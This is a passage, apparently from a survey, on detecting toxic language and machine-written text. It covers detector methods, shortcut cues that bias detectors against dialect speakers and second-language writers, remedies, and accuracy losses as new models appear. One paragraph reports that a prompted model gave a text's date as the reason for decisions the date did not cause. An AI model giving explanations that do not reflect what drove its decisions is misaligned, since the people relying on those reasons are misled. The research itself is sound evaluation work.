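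A base model's continuation is as machine-written as a chatbot's, but Pangram missed more than nine in ten of the base-model continuations, so in this test it was mostly detecting the style of post-trained models. This makes little difference to a teacher whose students all use chatbots, but it means that a "human" result does not prove a person wrote the text.

One zero-shot method uses the effect of post-training directly. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) compares how probable a text is for a post-trained model and for its base model. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is:

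score = ln P(x | post-trained model) − ln P(x | base model)

If the post-trained model gives a phrase a probability of 1/50 and the base model gives it 1/400, the phrase adds ln 8, or about 2.1, to the score. With two small Llama models, the method averaged 91.8% on the DetectRL benchmark, higher than log rank, Binoculars and ReMoDetect, a detector trained for the task.

### Reading a detector's features

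A fine-tuned network gives a score without showing which properties of the text produced it. Its vectors are hard to interpret because a single number in them may respond to several unrelated properties. Dugan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what such a detector had learned.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector x as a much longer list of features h, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then reconstructs x from the list:

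h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The function σ usually replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second is the sum of the sizes of the features, multiplied by λ. Using many features at once leads to a large penalty, so each feature tends to represent one thing a person can name.

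Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, to detect machine-written text, and trained sparse autoencoders on four of its layers. For each feature, another language model read ten example texts, described the feature in at most 20 words, and then predicted from the description alone how strongly the feature would respond to 50 texts. Dugan and colleagues kept the features whose predicted and actual strengths had a correlation above 0.7, and trained a logistic regression on them. They repeated the procedure on the original Gemma 2, which had not been trained for detection.

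The table gives the AUROC of each detector on texts from the training collection and on two other test sets.

| Detector | Training collection | Separate COLING test | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Style features (gram2vec) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Readable features of the fine-tuned model | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
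| Readable features of the original model, autoencoders adapted to the task's texts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Limiting the detector to readable features reduced its accuracy only slightly. The last row is more surprising, since the original model's features did better on unfamiliar texts than the fine-tuned detector did. Dugan and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 learned to represent machine-written text during pretraining.

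They also listed the features that most affected the detectors they had trained on peer reviews. The table shows how many reviews activated some of these features.

| Feature | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| Double colon after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
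| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See" as a pointer to another passage | 42,744 | 755 |

These descriptions are approximate. Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of them against exact search patterns and found that about half were accurate. The others tended to cover more cases than the feature responded to.

A toxicity developer can predict many useful cues, such as slurs and threats, from the definition of toxic language. "Machine-written" doesn't describe wording, so nobody could have predicted that the double colon would be a cue. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit may be a legitimate cue if models show it consistently in different settings. That seems reasonable for identifying a known generator, but the cue disappears once someone removes the formatting.

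### Frontier models as prompted detectors

In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a short story it had published, and many people mocked the magazine for this. Two months earlier, Hao had called asking a language model to identify AI writing "highly unreliable". In December, Desai and colleagues released a study showing that the newest language models had become about as accurate as the detector Pangram.

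Their prompt gives the model one document, with no examples, tools or web access. The model must first list its observations, with a quotation for each, and say which way each one points and how strongly. It then weighs the evidence and estimates, from 0 to 1, how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from AI. A score of at least 0.5 counts as AI. Desai and colleagues ran ten models on their full collection, drawn from 24 public datasets, and 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. The first three columns of the table show the percentage of documents whose prose the detector labelled correctly.

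| Detector | Human text | Fully machine-written text | Human ideas in AI prose | False positives on English human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0 | 98.9 | 83.3 | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 82.4 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7 | 97.3 | 81.3 | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8 | 93.4 | 62.5 | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9 | 96.7 | Not scored | 0.00% |

The third column is lower partly because it includes very lightly edited texts. Gemini's false positive rate of 0.01% reflects a single mistake, so the difference between Gemini and Pangram could easily be due to chance.

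Most of this ability is recent. On the smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, labelled the prose correctly 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. Some of the public datasets may have been in the models' training data, but accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices. Pangram 4.1 costs $0.05 per 100 words, or $376 per 1,000 documents of average length. Other leading models fell between the two, with recorded costs of $55 for Claude Opus 5.5, $93 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $195 for Claude Fable 5.2. One team member works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, and both companies supported the research, so both sides of the comparison had commercial interests.

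Unlike Pangram, the prompted models explain their answers, but an explanation may not show what caused the decision. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave as a reason that a text must be human-written because a date in it predated modern language models. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's decisions about the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The model apparently cited the date for decisions it would have made anyway.

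### Why prompting works differently for the two tasks

Moderators like prompted detectors mainly because a platform can write its own policy. Synthetic-text detection rarely needs a platform-specific policy, except when a person and a model wrote the text together. It moved towards prompting only once frontier models became accurate enough.

Prompted toxicity detectors have not caught up with trained ones in the same way. In Edman and colleagues' comparison, a prompted GPT5-mini did much worse than a smaller fine-tuned model, mainly because it had no information about how particular annotators had labelled particular posts. A model can learn a lot about how chatbots write from training on general text, but it can't learn those annotators' decisions that way.

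The comparison isn't quite fair to toxicity detection, though. GPT5-mini is smaller and older than the best models Desai and colleagues tested, and a tweet contains much less evidence than a 750-word document. Newer models may well do better on toxicity too, but they would still have to infer how the annotators had interpreted the label.

Cost also matters more for toxicity detection. An editor may check only a few dozen submissions for synthetic text, while Perspective handles 500 million requests a day. Even at a tenth of what GPT-6.1 Sol cost per document, those requests would cost about $1.35 million a day.

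| | Toxicity detection | Synthetic-text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Annotators' judgments | Records of who or what wrote each text |
| Useful features | Insults, slurs, threats, hostile meaning, the target of a remark | Word frequencies, punctuation, sentence structure, formatting, predictability |
| Shared methods | N-gram and style features with a linear model or random forest, fine-tuned encoders, prompted language models | The same |
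| Methods not shared | Platform policies in the prompt, models that predict how annotators will divide | Perplexity, token rank, probability curvature, Binoculars, watermarks, typing records |

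## Wrong cues learned from training data, and the writers they harm

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a detector's training data but isn't part of what the label means. Detectors learn shortcuts because shortcuts lower the training loss, just as good cues do. The resulting errors can depend on what a text mentions, who wrote it, or how researchers collected the training texts. A remedy for one kind of error often does nothing for the others.

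### How an identity word becomes a shortcut

An early toxicity detector at Jigsaw gave very high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

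In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At these rates, 500 of every 100,000 comments would contain "gay", and 288 of the 500, or 58%, would be toxic. Suppose a logistic regression classifier has this word as its only feature. Its loss is lowest when its score for comments with the word equals the share of them that are toxic, which requires a bias of −2.27 and a weight of +2.58:

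score with "gay" = 1 / (1 + e^(2.27 − 2.58)) ≈ 0.58

A classifier that ignored the word "gay" would give every comment a score of 0.096, and its average loss on the 500 comments would be 1.39. Using the word lowers that loss to 0.68. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier that uses the word flags every comment containing it, including the 212 harmless ones.

A real detector has many other features, which can make the shortcut unnecessary. If insults and threats already push the scores of toxic comments towards 1, and their absence keeps the scores of harmless ones near 0, training has little error left to correct and barely changes the weight of "gay". Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that could take context into account. But by the figures above, its training data had only about 270 harmless comments containing the word, too few to make the network learn to tell harmless uses from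 toxic ones.

### What a comment mentions

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with many identity terms. "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [identity]" is toxic. This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. An unbiased detector should have the same false positive rate (FPR) for every term t, so they added up the deviations from the overall rate:

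false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

For example, suppose the test has the same number of harmless sentences for each of three terms, and the detector wrongly flags 2%, 4% and 30% of them. The overall rate is 12%, and the three rates differ from it by 10, 8 and 18 points, which add up to 36.

A separate AUROC for each group can miss this kind of bias completely. Dixon and colleagues simulated a detector that gave higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each group, toxic comments still usually scored above harmless ones, and the AUROC was 0.93 for all three. The AUROC fell to 0.79 when they combined the groups, because some harmless comments about short people outscored toxic comments about the others.

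The harm depends on what the operator does with the scores. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss gay life there. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others.

Templates are short and artificial, so researchers also needed real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large collection in which crowd workers had marked references to identity. Tests on such comments show that newer encoders have the same weakness. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on about 269,000 comments from the CivilComments dataset and divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. BERT was 92.6% accurate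 overall but only 59.0% accurate on its worst group. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%.

### How researchers collected the texts

Classifiers also learn shortcuts unrelated to identity. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examines datasets that researchers built with keyword searches. In one widely used collection of racist and sexist tweets, words such as "football" and "commentator" predicted abuse because the searches found many sexist remarks about women who report on sport. One user wrote nearly all the racist tweets, so a classifier could do well by learning that person's favourite phrases.

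Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, retested leading classifiers on the same collection, with no user's tweets in both the training and the test data. The scores fell sharply because the earlier results had depended partly on recognizing authors rather than hate speech.

Synthetic-text detectors have the same problem. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four ordinary classifiers on measurable properties of a text, such as sentence length, grammatical mistakes and the share of pronouns. They kept the 30 most useful of 38 features for each of two benchmarks. The PAN benchmark consists of essays, news and fiction, and some of its human texts come from old books. The COLING benchmark is much larger and includes peer reviews, Reddit posts and scientific papers. The table gives F1 scores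 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

Pudasaini and colleagues emphasize that the classifiers trained on PAN lost 19 to 30 points when tested on COLING, while those trained on COLING lost almost nothing on PAN. But much of the first drop comes from COLING being harder. The support vector machine trained on PAN scored 76.6 there, and the one trained on COLING itself scored 76.8. The classifiers trained on COLING failed more clearly, scoring 13 to 19 points lower on PAN than those trained on PAN.

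Even an F1 of 80 is weak on these two benchmarks, because about 63% of the texts in both are machine-written and a program that flagged everything would score about 77. The best COLING classifier wasn't much more selective. It wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in its own benchmark, a false positive rate of 74%.

The most influential feature on PAN was the variety of parts of speech, while on COLING it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well a standard program could compress the text. The median number of paragraphs was 17 in the human texts that the classifier correctly passed, but 1 in both the machine-written texts it correctly flagged and the human texts it wrongly flagged. A person's essay that lost its line breaks when entered into a web form would therefore look more machine-written. Short texts also caused errors, and the most common length of a wrongly flagged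 human text was 34 words.

These results come from simple classifiers with hand-picked features. A fine-tuned network may learn better cues, but it can also learn strange ones. For *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) fine-tuned a Czech version of RoBERTa to detect machine-written text and tested it on essays by Czech schoolchildren and by people learning Czech. The children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but keep two words on the same line. With these characters left in, the detector wrongly flagged 28% of the children's essays and 48% of the learners', which looked like bias against the learners. Once the characters were replaced, it flagged 58% of the children's essays, a higher rate than for the learners'.

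An invisible formatting character, the non-breaking space, had reversed the apparent direction of the bias. It did not occur in the training data, and Al Ali and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a general rule that rare characters indicate a human writer.

### Who wrote it: dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on existing tweet datasets and compared their errors by dialect. The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users.

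Part of this bias came from the annotators, who had labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. In an experiment, Sap, Card and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, or asked them to consider the writer's likely race. These annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive than annotators who saw only the text. The workers who labelled the original datasets had no such information.

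Dialect bias is harder to notice than identity-word bias because annotators can share it. They know that "I am a gay man" is harmless, so when a detector flags it, the test labels show the error. But when annotators mistake harmless dialect for toxic language, a detector that makes the same mistake looks accurate on every test set they labelled.

There is less evidence about dialect and synthetic-text detectors. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors on human-written texts from 41 subgroups. Desklib, the strongest, had an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on student essays by girls and boys but only 0.27 on texts in African American English. But the dialect texts were mostly social media posts, and Desklib scored only 0.47 on those in standard American English, so length and format probably explain much of the difference. *BAID* also reports precision and recall instead of false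 positive rates, so it is unclear how many writers the detectors would have wrongly accused.

### Who wrote it: second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias in synthetic-text detectors concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on two sets of essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

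Liang and colleagues attribute this to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the text. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and choose common words, which makes their text more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the words in the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

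The editing experiment is stronger evidence about the cause than the comparison of the two groups. The groups differed in age, country and assignment as well as native language, and 179 essays is a small sample, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, raises a related objection. If texts look more machine-like when people write under strict rules, part of the difference between groups may come from the conditions in which they usually write, such as language exams.

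Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It flagged 23% of Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the gap was smaller but still large. The gap nearly disappeared in Czech, with false positive rates of 2% for learners and 1% for native-speaking schoolchildren.

The Czech learners' essays were harder for a language model to predict than the children's. Al Ali and colleagues explain that learners tend to use fewer words, which makes a text more predictable, but also make grammatical mistakes, which makes it less predictable. Czech words have many different endings, so there are more opportunities for mistakes. Predictability doesn't explain Plagramme's errors on the English essays, because Plagramme's scores for those essays had almost no correlation with predictability.

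Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran a much larger test, with 16 detectors and 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. English learners wrote 10,664 of the essays. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of being an English learner from those of sex, race, family income, essay length and perplexity. Most detectors were more likely to flag English learners' essays, but the effect was both statistically significant and substantial in only four.

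Those four detectors performed poorly on a separate test with student essays. Their AUROCs were 0.26, 0.48, 0.67 and 0.81, so two of them did worse than chance. The three best detectors, with AUROCs above 0.9, scored learners' essays only 0.001 to 0.047 higher on average than other students' essays. This suggests that better detectors can largely avoid the bias, at least among American school students.

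Other attributes had less consistent effects. Most detectors flagged essays by poorer students less often than essays by richer students. But among learners, they flagged essays by non-white students much more often than essays by white students. Human experts showed no significant bias on any of these attributes, but their accuracy was between 45% and 53%, so they were mostly guessing.

### Polished prose by native speakers

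*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that synthetic-text detectors mainly harm people who write fluent, formal English. At its default threshold, Smirnov's detector, a fine-tuned ELECTRA encoder, wrongly flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students and 34% of *New York Times* articles. At a threshold that caught 90% of machine-written text from a familiar source, it flagged almost no essays by English learners.

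Smirnov argues that the detector responds to how typical a text is, which the encoder already represented before anyone trained it to detect machine-written text. Correcting the grammar in learners' essays raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.21. Making a generator choose less likely words lowered the scores, and 86 of 100 machine-written samples that the detector had caught then passed as human.

This result is compatible with that of Liang and colleagues, who lowered the flag rate by improving learners' English, if the detector treats predictable text as machine-written. They asked for richer vocabulary, which makes a text less predictable, while correct grammar makes it more predictable. Which writers such a detector harms depends on whether their vocabulary, mistakes or polish has the largest effect. *Who Writes What* (2025) similarly warns that advanced learners may write prose as polished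 as a language model's.

Smirnov overstates the case in calling this unfairness a structural property of how detection works, since Pangram rarely flagged older web pages in Visokay and colleagues' test. Smirnov's strongest results come from smaller open detectors, and two of the six public fine-tuned detectors he compared showed little of the problem. But a detector with a very low overall rate of false flags can still flag a small group of writers often, so even a detector like Pangram needs separate tests on essays by learners.

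### Removing shortcuts and what it costs

Researchers have tried several remedies, which address different errors.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Effect on that error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless texts with identity words (Dixon and colleagues) | What a comment mentions | AUROC on templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960 | AUROC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.959 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups (Ravuru and Srivastava) | What a comment mentions | Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% | Overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0% |
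| Adding random characters and spaces (Al Ali and colleagues) | How researchers collected the texts | False positive rate on thesis abstracts fell from 66% to 35% | Share of machine-written encyclopedia articles missed rose from 11% to 16% |
| Penalizing the use of predictability (Smirnov) | Who wrote the text | No reduction in false flags on formal prose | Score on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.94 to as low as 0.36 |

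**Balanced data** removes the correlation that a classifier could use as a shortcut. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity words, enough to bring the toxic share for each word down to the average for the whole dataset. By the figures above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 of these passages, which would reduce its weight in the one-word classifier to about zero. They also matched comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be shorter.

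The extra passages needed no new annotation because encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were harmless. As a control, Dixon and colleagues trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, and its AUROC on the templates fell slightly, to 0.946. The improvement therefore came from the identity words, not from the additional text.

This remedy works only for words that someone thought to check. It also can't correct dialect bias while annotators keep mislabelling the dialect, because more tweets with the same wrong labels would strengthen the shortcut. Developers would have to give annotators more context and have them label the tweets again. A detector trained on the new labels might seem less accurate on the old test set, where the mistakes still count as correct answers.

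Balancing a dataset of human and synthetic texts means making the two kinds as similar as possible except in origin. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, gave each generator the titles of human texts, in prompts such as "Write a recipe for" followed by the title. Pangram's mirrors serve the same purpose. Matching titles prevents a detector from relying on the topic, but other differences can remain. In RAID, the human texts averaged 379 tokens and the GPT-3 texts only 186, so a detector trained on both could still tell them apart by length.

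**Counterfactual examples** are copies of a text that differ only in the suspected cue. A developer could replace "gay" with "tall" in a copy of "I am a gay man" and label both sentences the same way, so that the identity word no longer predicts the label. But someone has to check the labels, because swapping the word can change whether a sentence is hateful. For example, "Gay people shouldn't be allowed to teach" attacks a group that faces discrimination, while the same sentence about tall people sounds like a joke.

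Al Ali and colleagues used a cruder version of this idea to counter formatting cues. They inserted random characters and varied the spaces in their texts. This generally reduced false positives, but the detector still flagged about a third of the essays by schoolchildren and learners.

**Causal tests** check whether a detector uses a cue that predicts the label. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read training texts without their labels and propose patterns, each a short program that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edited texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and a different model checked the edits. If the edits significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, they concluded that the classifier had relied on the pattern.

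The last step matters because a cue can be common in the data without influencing the classifier. On a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests, but BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. On CivilComments, both networks relied on all ten patterns found, six of which involved identity words. A simpler search for words associated with toxicity found only insults, which are mostly legitimate cues.

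To remove the shortcuts, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the last layer. The new training sample had equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, both with and without each pattern. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, or 16 more mistakes per 1,000 comments, but the model made far fewer mistakes on the group where it had been least accurate.

Another of their remedies, which used the discovered patterns to train a separate model of the bias and correct for it, had a different drawback. For all eight identities, the detector was better at recognizing harmless comments than a version that used only insult words, but worse at recognizing toxic ones. People could mention their identity with less risk of a false flag, but the detector missed more attacks on them.

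The tests also depend on the edits leaving the original label correct, which 94 of 100 did in a manual check. A pattern has to be simple enough to write as a program, which rules out many differences of style and probably most of what distinguishes a dialect.

Combining classifiers can reduce the dependence on any one set of cues. Pudasaini and colleagues averaged the outputs of their four classifiers and tested the result on a third collection that none of them had trained on. Among the classifiers trained on PAN, the best single one had an average F1 of 64.0, while the combination reached 94.6. The gain is surprisingly large given that all four had learned from the same texts and features, and it needs confirmation on other collections. Stowe and Patil, in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, compared 15 detectors on ten datasets and found that none did best on all of them.

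Predictability is the hardest cue to remove, because it is partly a valid sign of synthetic text. Smirnov tried six kinds of intervention, and none reduced false flags on formal prose while still detecting text from unfamiliar generators as well as before. When the ELECTRA detector was set to catch 90% of text from such generators, it also flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections. Recalibrating the scores for one group of writers moved some of the false flags to another group.

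The only solution Smirnov found was to train on formal human texts labelled as human, which requires new examples for every kind of writer. Pangram does something similar when it retrains on its own false positives. Penalizing predictability is risky because standard tests may not reveal the damage. In Smirnov's experiments, AUROC on text like the training data fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

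## Text that changes after training

A detector can learn good cues and still fail later, because the texts it classifies change while its weights stay the same. Distribution shift is any difference between a detector's training texts and the texts it classifies in use.

Some changes in text come from a new domain or platform, as when a school buys a detector trained on news articles. Others occur when people coin slang or find new targets for abuse, or when companies release new language models. Writers can also disguise a text so that a detector misclassifies it.

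A single new word can cause a toxic language detector to miss an insult. The toy classifier with weights for "you" and "idiot" gave "You are an idiot" a score of 0.71. If people replaced "idiot" with an insult coined after training, the classifier would have no weight for the new word and the score would drop to 0.17, although the comment would be just as rude.

### A new domain or prompt

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, measured how well synthetic-text detectors perform when one condition changes at a time. They collected 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models wrote a counterpart to every text under six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 machine-written texts. The researchers removed giveaways such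 as "Certainly!" and bullet points. For each of the 168 combinations of model, prompt and domain, they then fine-tuned two separate detectors, one from a version of the RoBERTa encoder and one from a version of DeBERTa.

The detectors were almost perfect on new texts with the same prompt, model and domain as their training texts. Changing the prompt usually made little difference, but accuracy fell to 80–89% with prompts that included three human texts as examples. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama. Changing the domain caused the largest drop. In the worst case, detectors trained on abstracts were 57% accurate on news, compared with 50% for guessing.

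To explain the drops, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, such as the use of pronouns, verb tenses and the passive voice. For each feature, they compared the gap between human and machine texts in the training data with the same gap in the test data:

shift = (human − machine, in training) − (human − machine, in testing)

Suppose passive verbs are 4 points more common in human abstracts than in machine-written ones, but only 1 point more common in human news than in machine-written news. The shift in this gap from abstracts to news is then 3 points.

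No single feature explained the results. The strongest overall correlation with accuracy was 0.42, for the past tense when the generator changed. That correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation. A few narrower comparisons had correlations above 0.7, but the two encoders depended on different features. After a correction for the number of features tested, none was significantly related to accuracy across domains, where the drops were largest.

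The method may have hidden some relationships because it gives shifts a sign. In the example, the shift is +3 from abstracts to news and −3 from news to abstracts. If mismatches in both directions lowered performance equally, the correlation would be zero, however large the drop.

Dugan and colleagues tested an open detector, RADAR, in the RAID benchmark. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, it caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews.

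### Toxicity detectors on another dataset

Toxicity detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar collections, and for them the label's meaning may change along with the texts. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on OLID, an English dataset of about 13,200 posts labelled offensive or not. The model's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.795 on OLID's test set. They then tested it on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in three languages. The last column below gives the F1 a program would get by calling every post offensive, calculated from the share of offensive posts.

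| MLMA test set | Offensive posts | Detector's F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.2% | 0.431 | 0.47 |
| French | 79.6% | 0.366 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 72.7% | 0.254 | 0.42 |

The 36-point drop in English can't be due to language. Changing the language as well added another 6.5 points to the drop in French and 17.7 in Arabic. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the loss to different ideas of what is offensive. OLID emphasizes insults and swearing, while the researchers who compiled MLMA searched for identity words and included a lot of indirect discrimination without swearing. Converting the labels may have made the drop look larger, because Ren and colleagues counted every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal". They report that an earlier comparison of four English datasets found drops of 2 to 30 points.

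Training a detector on new labelled examples helps, but it can make the detector worse on the data it was trained on earlier. When Ren and colleagues continued training on 500 English posts from MLMA, the F1 on MLMA rose to 0.510 and the F1 on OLID fell to 0.435. The OLID figure is the average of three runs that scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248, so a single run is an unreliable guide. Mixing OLID posts into a larger set of new training data limited the loss on OLID to about 3 or 4 points, with a similar or slightly larger gain on MLMA.

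Another approach is to train on more varied hate speech. The detectors in *PersonaHate* were trained on machine-written examples and performed fairly consistently across four benchmarks with different labelling schemes. The best detector had an F1 above 70% on three of them.

### New language models

Each new generator may shift the distribution of text that synthetic-text detectors have to classify. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, studied how each release affects detection. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, dated 2018 or earlier. Each model first reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from those points.

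Nakajima and Mizuno fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on these texts and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. They also converted curved quotation marks and similar typography to plain characters, so that the detectors couldn't use them as a shortcut.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. But text from a new version usually appears before anyone has trained a detector on it. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions. They caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family.

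A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. One trained only on Qwen2.5 caught 86% of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, while one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. Newer detectors can also miss text from older models. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so a journal that replaced its old detector with one of them would miss text that people had written with GPT-4.

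Vocabulary goes a long way towards predicting these failures. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each version used each word and compared the resulting distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

Here M(w) is the average of P(w) and Q(w), and each sum runs over all words w. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. If two models used only the words "show" and "reveal", and "show" made up three quarters of one model's words and a quarter of the other's, the divergence would be 0.19.

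Across all 253 pairs of versions, detection tended to be worse when the divergence was larger (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor. A journal could use the divergence as an early warning, since measuring it requires only a sample of the new model's rewrites, but the correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures.

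Even with training data from all 23 versions, a journal would have to choose which kind of error to accept. The table shows three ways to combine the data and how each performed on Muse-Glimmer, the hardest version.

| Screening method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, flagging a text if any one of them does | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23 detectors, with a joint limit on false flags | About 1% | About 17% |
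| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |

Each of the 23 detectors flags 1% of human-written abstracts. If their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 21% (1 − 0.99²³). The actual figure is lower because some detectors flag the same abstracts.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector, on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model version. Pangram flagged one human abstract. It labelled between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer) of each version's rewrites as fully human-written, and this share had no significant relation to release date. Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models had failed on GPT-5, but Pangram missed fewer rewrites by GPT-5 than by any other version, and its developers had probably trained it on GPT-5 output. Pangram also missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences, compared with 27% in the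 social sciences.

The miss rates may not apply to Pangram 4, which the test did not include. The very low false positive rate comes from abstracts at least eight years old, so it wouldn't reflect any change since then in how scientists write.

### New words and new targets

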